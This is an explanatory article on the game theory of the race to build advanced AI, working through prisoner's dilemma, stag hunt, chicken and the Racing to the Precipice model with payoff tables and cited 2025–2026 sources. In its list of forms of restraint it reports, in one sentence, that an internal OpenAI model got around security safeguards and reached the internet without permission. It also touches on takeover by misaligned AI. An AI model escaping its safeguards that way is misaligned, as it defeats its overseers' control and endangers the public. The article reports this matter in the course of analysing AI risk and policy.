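# Cooperation and Defection in the Race to Build Advanced AI: When One Developer Should Hold Back

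## What it means to cooperate or defect in a race to build AI

The AI race is the competition among a few companies, and the states behind them, to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Its participants face a collective action problem. Most of them might prefer that everyone move more slowly, but a developer that slows down alone risks falling behind. In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a developer that holds back "cooperates" and one that goes as fast as it can "defects".

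### The players and the prize

Most of the leading companies are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the American companies are within a few months of one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). With leads that short, a delay of a few weeks can change which company is ahead.

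Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of firms racing for market share and investors' money. States have broader aims. In the *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, the US president described AI as a technology that will define economic growth, national security and global competitiveness for decades.

Competition becomes a race when competitors believe that arriving first is worth much more than arriving second. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, suggest that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly set technical standards, enter new markets, and gain geopolitical leverage and military advantage. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thought on most or all economic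 and military tasks. They also concede that a latecomer might do well by learning from the leader, and if that advantage were large enough, there would be much less reason to hurry.

Building AI faster can make it less safe because capability and safety work draw on the same people, computers and time. A developer can always go faster by taking resources away from risk reduction, as Abraham and colleagues point out, and it can also reduce risk by moving resources the other way. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees in November 2026 from teams that make its models more capable to safety projects. Some of that work is on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers intend.

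How much a developer improves safety by holding back depends on when it does so and how it uses the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers had little to learn from them. But he thinks one or two extra years of alignment work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

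### What holding back looks like

*Restraint* here means deliberately developing or releasing AI more slowly, or with more safety work, than a developer could. *Racing* means developing at the greatest speed available. Sergey Brin's push for 60-hour weeks on Google's AI team, which Abraham and colleagues mention, is a small example of racing. Restraint comes in several forms:

- A developer can pause training. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported.
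- It can slow training down, or slow the use of one model to build the next. Anthropic plans an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier (the most capable AI in existence) and using it for research on more capable successors.
- It can delay release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, counts paused model launches among Anthropic's voluntary practices.
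- It can test for longer, or let outsiders test. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators from outside organisations who have much the same access as employees.
- It can share what it learns about safety, so that rivals can copy the methods.

These moves differ in how much a developer gives up. Publishing a safety method slows a developer only a little and may make its rivals' systems less dangerous. Delaying a release costs revenue, but the developer can still use the finished model in-house, including for research on its successor, so its lead in capability may not shrink. (The 14-day wait is aimed at this in-house use.) Pausing training directly reduces the lead. A rival deciding whether to reciprocate would want to know which of these moves the developer had made, which can be hard to tell from outside the company.

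Restraint also varies in whether it depends on what other developers do. *Unilateral restraint* means holding back whether or not others do. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve alignment and to secure the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. No incident had forced the delay, and he did not make it conditional on any other company doing the same.

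*Conditional restraint* starts or continues only if named rivals also hold back. Amodei's position on China is conditional in this way only for slowdowns beyond a certain length. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, and that beyond that point projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. If the lead is six months, American companies could slow down by six months whatever China does, but a seventh month would require China to slow down as well.

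Developers who agree to hold back rely on a shared text that sets out the terms. In September 2026, the heads of five technology companies and the president of OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is a weak example of agreed restraint because the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and the signatories agreed on safety work without agreeing to slow down.

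### The prisoner's dilemma, worked through

A simple model with two developers can help explain why restraint is hard to sustain. Each developer either holds back or races, and both choose once, at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Abraham and colleagues built a model of this kind for two countries, and the arithmetic is the same for two companies. The structure below is theirs, and the numbers are only illustrative.

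Suppose that building AGI first is worth 10 and building it second is worth 2, since the loser still gets some use out of the technology. If both developers race or both hold back, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, it has a 75% chance of being first. If either or both race, each developer loses 1 for the added risk of catastrophe, because a dangerous system would harm more than the company that built it.

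A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. Here each payoff is an average over coming first and coming second, weighted by the chances:

- If both hold back, each gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6.
- If both race, each gets the same 6 minus the shared cost of 1, which is 5.
- If one races alone, the racer gets ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 − 1 = 7.
- The developer that held back while the other raced gets ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 − 1 = 3.

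In the table, the first number in each cell is Developer 1's payoff and the second is Developer 2's.

| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Developer 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Game theorists have standard names for the four payoffs. The 7 is the temptation payoff, T, for defecting against a cooperator. The 6 is the reward, R, for mutual cooperation, and the 5 is the punishment, P, for mutual defection. The 3 is the sucker's payoff, S, for cooperating with someone who defects. A game is a *prisoner's dilemma* when T > R > P > S.

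If Developer 2 holds back, Developer 1 gets 6 by holding back and 7 by racing. If Developer 2 races, Developer 1 gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. Racing is therefore Developer 1's *best response* in both cases, meaning the move that gives a player the most given what the other does. A move that is best whatever the other player does is a *dominant strategy*. Developer 2 faces the same payoffs, so racing is dominant for it too, and both developers race and get 5 each.

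Mutual racing is an *equilibrium*, meaning that each developer's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone. A developer that stopped racing while the other continued would drop from 5 to 3. No other cell is an equilibrium. If neither is racing, either can gain 1 by starting, and if only one is racing, the other can gain 2 by joining in. Yet both would prefer mutual restraint, where each gets 6, to mutual racing, where each gets 5.

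Developer 1 would do better by racing even if it were certain that Developer 2 would hold back, so the argument doesn't depend on distrust. Reassurance therefore can't solve a prisoner's dilemma. Either something has to change the payoffs, or the players have to meet repeatedly, so that defecting now brings losses later.

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had both kept silent.

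In the AI version, each developer loses a point when both race because of the added danger. Their efforts cancel, so each has an even chance of coming first, just as if both had held back. Each still has an incentive to race, because racing always raises a developer's own chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, which is worth 2 points given the gap of 8 between first and second place. A developer who races against a restrained rival loses 1 point to the danger this creates, but one who races against a racing rival keeps the full gain, because the rival has already created the danger.

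Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer creates all of the shared risk, so a second adds none, and they list this among the model's limitations. If a second racer added enough risk of its own (more than 2, with these numbers), the best response to a racing rival would be to hold back. The game would also change if the shared risk were above 2 instead of 1. Racing against a restrained rival would no longer be the better choice, and the game would become a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by matching the other's move. The table shows how two sensible developers can get stuck racing, but it can't establish that real ones are in this position. That would require knowing the real payoffs, and people disagree widely about those.

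### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about slowing down often go wrong because the speakers are answering different questions, which can have different answers even for the same payoff table. One question is what a self-interested developer will do, another is what a developer that cares about everyone's survival should do, and a third is what would be best if a single rule bound all developers.

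With the numbers above, we can predict that a self-interested developer will race. It takes into account its own loss of 1 in a catastrophe, but not the harm it imposes on others. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But the prediction depends on how accurate the payoffs are. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 while acknowledging that slowing down is a competitive disadvantage, so simple commercial payoffs probably don't fully describe their incentives.

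Suppose instead that Developer 1 counts Developer 2's payoff as heavily as its own. If Developer 2 holds back, the total is 12 when Developer 1 also holds back and 10 when it races, so Developer 1 should hold back. If Developer 2 is certain to race, the total is 10 either way (3 + 7 or 5 + 5), so Developer 1 has no reason in this model to prefer either move. Its decision then depends on facts the table leaves out, such as whether a second racer adds danger, whether its own AI would be safer than its rival's, and whether its restraint would lead anyone else to slow down.

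Anthropic has taken a view on some of those facts. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name, reports the company's claim that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more hopeful about the influence of a single company's example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Both positions could be right, since a hiring advantage might spread a testing routine but be far too weak to spread a pause. Both are also claims about how rivals react, and caring about everyone's survival doesn't settle whether they are true.

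If a single rule bound every developer, the table would lose the cells where one races alone. Only 6, 6 (both hold back) and 5, 5 (both race) would remain, so both developers would choose to hold back. With this situation in mind, the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing the whole frontier. They don't ask their employers to slow down alone. Pacing means keeping the growth of capabilities in step with progress on safety, which need not involve stopping.

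Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Showing that a binding slowdown would be best for everybody doesn't show that one company should slow down by itself, and showing that companies will race doesn't show that they ought to. In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines a prediction about what companies and states will do with a judgement about the result. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. The first reason applies only if authoritarian states keep developing AI. If a verifiable rule bound them too, the case against a pause would have to rest on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that developers can make it safe without a pause.

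## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

The payoff table in the previous section turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt once the added danger lowers each developer's payoff by more than 2 points. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter does best by hunting the stag if the other does too, but gets nothing if the other chases rabbits. In the letters used above, R > T > P > S, so a developer does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting against one. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both developers prefer the first.

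The distinction affects what a slowdown would need. Reassurance can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a developer that is certain its rival will hold back has enough reason to do the same.

Many people who think a slowdown is hopeless see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control deal on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) seemed "extremely unstable" because the incentive to break out of it would be too great. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and responds with a small game-theoretic model.

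### Putting catastrophe into the payoffs

Two developers each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race with a safe AI is worth W, and losing to a rival's safe AI is worth L, which is negative. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability p, which costs both developers C. The first system to arrive is assumed to be able to defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system matters for safety. If nobody builds, nothing changes and each gets 0. The other payoffs follow:

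- A developer that builds alone gets (1 − p)W − pC.
- Its rival gets (1 − p)L − pC.
- If both build, each wins half the time and gets (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pC.

The post sets L = −W, assuming that the winner takes from the loser whatever it gains. When both build, the wins and losses cancel, leaving each with −pC.

Against a rival that builds, building is always better. It gives −pC, while holding back gives −(1 − p)W − pC, which is lower for any p below 100%. Against a rival that holds back, building gives (1 − p)W − pC and holding back gives 0. So building is better only if (1 − p)W > pC, which rearranges to

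p < p* = W/(W + C).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below p* and a stag hunt above it. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1, C = 9), p* is 10%.

At p = 5%, a lone builder gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50:

| p = 5% | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| Developer 1 builds | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

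At p = 20%, a lone builder gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.00:

| p = 20% | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds back | 0, 0 | −2.60, −1.00 |
| Developer 1 builds | −1.00, −2.60 | −1.80, −1.80 |

In the second table, a developer whose rival holds back would be worse off building, even though it would be sure to come first. It builds only if it expects the rival to build, because it then gets −1.80 by building and −2.60 by holding back.

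The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that mutual restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the model, 50% is the threshold for someone who thinks catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so the post concludes that an agreement is possible by the lab chiefs' own estimates, at least as far as game theory goes.

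That conclusion depends on the ratio of C to W, which nobody has measured. One reader of the post objected that getting superintelligence soon could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If that makes W as large as C, p* is back at 50%. Other writers think racers overestimate W. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States, and that China might start a preventive war before the monopoly arrived. Halving W to 0.5 while C stays at 9 lowers p* to about 5%. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also doubts that going fast is clearly good, even for a selfish player.

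### How sure of the rival a developer must be

Even in a stag hunt, holding back can be unwise because the rival may still build. The post gives only the threshold p*, but its payoffs also imply a second one.

Suppose Developer 1 thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Building always gains it (1 − p)W compared with holding back. Against a rival that holds back, building turns a standstill into a win, and against one that builds, it turns a loss into an even chance (in each case, only if the winner's AI is safe). Building costs it pC only when the rival holds back, because a rival that builds has already created the danger. Holding back is therefore the better bet when q × pC > (1 − p)W, or

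q > q* = (1 − p)W/(pC).

With W = 1 and C = 9 as before, the required confidence falls quickly as the risk rises:

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Required chance that the rival holds back (q*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

A developer that puts the risk at 12% is in a stag hunt but should still build unless it is more than 81% sure that its rival will hold back. Wagman (2026) makes the same point informally in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

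Fear of losing raises q*, but as the post notes, it can't by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however terrible losing would be, because L does not appear in p*. At p = 20%, a developer that thinks losing is three times as bad as winning is good (L = −3) needs to be 62% sure that its rival will hold back, up from 44%. If losing merely means missing out (L = 0), 29% is enough.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, the severity of a disaster has no effect on when a player deploys its AI. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives because its ability to strike back deters the other side, and the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is. In the AI race, by contrast, the paper argues that waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe.

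The harm from a catastrophe also drops out of the W, L, C model, but only when the rival is certain to build (q = 0), a case covered in a later section. If the rival might hold back, waiting lowers the risk. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, leaves out this condition when it argues that ignoring the risk of extinction is rational because the risk is shared and only the winner gets the prize. A developer that creates the risk still bears all of its own share of the harm, even if its rival is also exposed. With a 50% chance of catastrophe and the numbers above, a developer that builds while its rival holds back gets 0.5 − 4.5 = −4.

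### Deadlock, chicken and harmony

Changing the model's assumptions can produce three other games.

In a *deadlock*, T > P > R > S. Each player does best by racing, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma. This happens when the risk is low and losing isn't too bad. If L = 0, two builders each get (1 − p)/2 − 9p, which is above zero when p is below about 5%. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that "AI race" is a misnomer, since a two-party race typically has a prize the two sides can't share. If they are right that the benefits of AI can be shared, the low-risk part of the model would be a deadlock, and the argument for slowing down would depend on the danger being substantial. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock within each round, where two unsafe players get 2 each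 and two safe players get 1 each. Over the whole race, it becomes a dilemma once the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13%.

*Chicken* is named after the game in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Its payoff order is T > R > S > P, so mutual racing is the worst outcome and each player wants to do the opposite of the other. The equilibria have one player racing and the other holding back. Suppose a lone builder causes catastrophe with a probability of 5%, but two competing builders cut corners, which raises the risk to 20%. A lone builder then gets 0.50 and its rival gets −1.40, while two builders get −1.80 each. A player that expects its rival to race does better by holding back, so each has an incentive to convince the other that it will race no matter what.

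Abraham and colleagues consider a game of chicken unrealistic, because in their model it could arise only if holding back improved a country's chance of coming first. This condition follows from their assumption that a second racer adds no risk. Without that assumption, their model can also produce a game of chicken.

In a *harmony* game, holding back is best whatever the other player does. The LessWrong model becomes a harmony game only when catastrophe is certain, because in that model the loser's AI can do no harm. If a dangerous system from the loser could still cause a catastrophe, with probability k, a second builder would add risk. Holding back would then be best even against a builder when p > W/(kC). With W = 1 and C = 9, that threshold is 11% if a dangerous system from the loser always causes catastrophe, and 22% if it does so half the time. The stag hunt therefore depends on the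 technological assumption that the first superintelligence can protect everyone from the second.

A single game may not describe the whole industry. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma over how fast to train their next models and in a stag hunt over whether to let in outside testers.

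### When RAND's dilemma stops being one

Although its title calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, the RAND study holds that it is one only under a certain condition. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a country holding back still beats one that races, and c the shared cost of the extra danger. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

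(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by racing against one that holds back. In the previous section's example, this gain was 0.25 × 8 = 2 and the cost was 1. If the cost is larger than the gain, the game is a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt.

Changing any one term in the inequality could end the dilemma. If racing helped less, so that a restrained country still came first 40% of the time, the gain would be 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and the dilemma would disappear. Sharing the benefits of AI so that second place was worth 7 would have a similar effect, since the gain would be 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. A higher estimate of the danger would also end the dilemma. If racing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, c exceeds 2 once the harm from the catastrophe is greater than 40, or four times the value of coming first.

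RAND's case for expecting a race therefore depends on what the United States and China believe. If both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, both will accelerate. If both came to believe the opposite, their incentives would favour cooperation, though each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues want ways for the two countries to share information and verify each other's commitments. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents for restraint between adversaries.

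The two models also describe different decisions. In RAND's model, somebody is certain to build AGI, and holding back means developing it at an ordinary pace, which is closer to the situation of a company considering a six-week delay. In the LessWrong model, holding back means that nobody builds superintelligence, which is closer to the situation of a government considering a ban.

Other models get a prisoner's dilemma by leaving catastrophe out of the players' payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues is worse off by definition. This definition may describe how some officials think, but it has no term for a disaster that hits both countries, so no level of danger could change the result. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General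 Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth in this model, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other.

### The argument that racing doesn't pay

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume and revise its payoffs one at a time. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

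| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting more risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of mutual racing by counting dangers besides a takeover by misaligned AI: the misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a breakdown of society under repeated shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Better alignment would prevent only the takeover. The other dangers also require laws, treaties and institutions, which take more time to develop than a race allows. Racing also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability, and a test that finds a model dangerous does little good if competition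 keeps the developer from stopping.

The second revision lowers the value of racing alone. Racers assume that the winner gets a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this may require a very large lead, which would be hard to gain and keep. Rivals can steal a model's weights, or train their own models on its outputs, and a state that feared permanent defeat might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. The last revision raises the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation would let countries develop safety methods together and would lower the risk of war.

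The first revision doesn't change the game, since 4 > 3 > 1 > 0 is still a prisoner's dilemma. The second matters most because it makes racing alone worth no more than mutual restraint, and any further drop in that payoff would make the game a stag hunt even without the third revision. This helps the argument, because the third revision is the weakest. It counts the benefits of an agreement as benefits of holding back, but two countries that merely happen to be going slowly wouldn't get all of them. However, the table leaves the payoff for racing alone unchanged when the extra risks are added. A lone racer also creates some danger, as in the LessWrong and RAND models, so that payoff could reasonably have been lowered sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, a scenario they consider unrealistic.

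Martin and Kelly (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the two countries in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in Just Security. They hold that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each. But a state can choose only its own restraint, and players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in a prisoner's dilemma too. The claim therefore distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma only if it means that each state would do best to hold back once the other had. This is true only if the risk is above p*, and acting on it requires confidence above q*. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) addresses the problem of confidence by arguing that constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

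### Where the stag hunt could fail

Players act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the true risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states and find that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each one's interest if both think losing control would be bad enough. They argue that this perception is growing, and cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a series of incidents in 2026 that made the risk of self-improving AI central to public debate. But signing a statement requires little sacrifice, and a government can worry about AI without thinking that the danger outweighs the benefits of winning the race.

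We also can't tell which game companies are in from the fact that they are racing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of both games. A developer might race because it thinks the risk is below p*, or because it thinks the risk is well above p* but expects its rivals to race anyway.

Disagreement about p is a bigger problem. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. So researchers fall on both sides of the 10% threshold in the worked example. Suppose Developer 1 puts the risk at 20% and Developer 2 puts it at 5%. Developer 2 will build whatever Developer 1 does. If Developer 1 knows this, its best response is to build as well, even though it regards the result as a disaster. Both will also build if both put the risk at 20% but each believes the other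 puts it at 5%. Something like this may be happening between the two leading countries. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each sees the other as the problem.

Developers may also disagree because each trusts its own work more than others' work. When a developer decides whether to build while its rival holds back, it considers the risk from its own system. A developer that puts this risk at 8% gets 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 by building alone, so it would race even if it thought anyone else's AI would be far more dangerous. A company founded on the belief that it is unusually careful could easily reason this way.

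When the developers are unequal, the models differ on which is more reluctant to stop. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both developers built. In the LessWrong model with L = −W, the leader would prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint whenever the risk was below about 8%. Even at a 20% risk, it would need to be 58% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, while the laggard would need to be only 16% sure. The leader has more to lose by holding back alone, because in this model a developer that does so is certain to lose the race.

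Roussel and colleagues get the opposite result. In their model, a state that pauses gives up speed for safety but stays in the competition. With the same 88% advantage, a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins 62% of the time, if the technology is fairly predictable and the winner takes all. This lets the leader be careful and tempts the laggard to gamble. If losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which they call "subversion". Above 3.6, both pause.

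Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on whether a pause gives away the lead. Amodei's view that American companies can slow down by as much as their lead over China fits the stag hunt, but a pause longer than the lead fits the prisoner's dilemma. The laggard's agreement may also depend on more than its fear of catastrophe. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

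Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are level. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense when a race for powerful military technology is closer. Both can be true, since a close race can make an agreement more valuable and also more tempting to break. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, racing is the only stable outcome for two equal states if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and pausing is the only stable outcome if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. In between, both outcomes are stable, and which one the states reach depends on how much they trust each other.

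Players in a stag hunt may not reach the better equilibrium. If they are already racing, neither gains by stopping first, so each has to believe that the other is about to stop too. The LessWrong post points out that a treaty in a stag hunt strictly speaking needs no enforcement, because neither side wants to break it while the other complies, but that verification and assurance are hard. Coordination gets harder with more developers, because one that keeps building is enough to create the danger. If a developer has four rivals and each is independently 80% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is about 41%, which is below the 44% that the two-player model requires at a 20% risk.

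## How competition leads developers to cut safety

In the games so far, a developer either races or holds back, and the probability p that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is fixed. Real developers also decide how long to test a model and how much computing power to use for alignment, so they partly choose p. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and much of the later work on AI races modifies its model.

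### Safety as a handicap

Each developer in the model has a capability, a number between 0 and µ that represents its skill and resources. It also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the danger, because only the winner's AI runs.

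A developer gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Here e is *enmity*, or how much a developer minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a catastrophe.

Enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and catastrophe. Despite the name, it needn't involve any hostility. In the previous section's notation, e = (W − L)/(W + C), so with W = 1, L = −1 and C = 9, enmity is only 0.2.

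Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can accept defeat, which gives it s(1 − e) on average. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Its own AI then works with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is its payoff. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

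The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake. If its lead is at least e, the leader can take every precaution.

Take a leader with a capability of 0.7, a laggard with 0.5, and enmity of 0.8:

| Leader's safety level | Laggard's payoff if it accepts defeat | Laggard's payoff if it overtakes (just under) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
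| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the leader took every precaution, the laggard would cut its own safety to just under 0.8 and win. The leader would cut its safety in response, and both would keep cutting until the leader's safety reached 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The leader would then win, with a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The laggard's threat to overtake leaves it worse off, since it still loses and gets 0.05 instead of the 0.20 it would get if the leader won with a completely safe AI. But the leader couldn't rely on a promise not to overtake, because the laggard would gain by breaking it as soon as the leader took more care.

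A lead of 0.4 would raise the leader's safety to 0.5. With an enmity of 0.2, as in the previous section, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety. A worse catastrophe makes developers more careful in this model, because a higher C means a lower e.

### More enmity, more rivals, more information

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for any number of developers, n, and for three assumptions about what they know. (Any result above 1 counts as 1.)

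- If nobody knows any capability, even its own, each developer chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each developer knows only its own capability, it divides that capability by 1 + e(n − 1) to get its safety level.
- If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over second place.

The no-information formula comes from considering the effects of a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, and it values winning se more than losing, so its expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also makes its AI riskier by ε, but this matters only if it wins, which has probability 1/n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when se/µ = 1/n.

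With µ = 2, and averaging over all the capabilities that developers might have, the formulas give these risks of catastrophe:

| | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 developers, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 developers, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 developers, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 developers, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between developers never reduces the risk, and adding developers usually increases it. This is because each developer has a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to make its own AI safe, or because it has a closer rival to hold off. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging projects and building trust between developers.

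As an exception, adding developers can lower the risk when they know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak developers cut corners under those conditions and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

Surprisingly, developers are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. With two developers, e = 1 and µ = 2, such a developer takes every precaution, because it can't tell if cutting corners would change whether it wins. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety to hold off its rival whenever its lead is less than 1, which happens three times out of four. The rest of the time, the leader learns that it is far ahead, but this can't make it any safer, because it would have taken every precaution anyway.

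Making private knowledge public can also reduce the danger. With two developers, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

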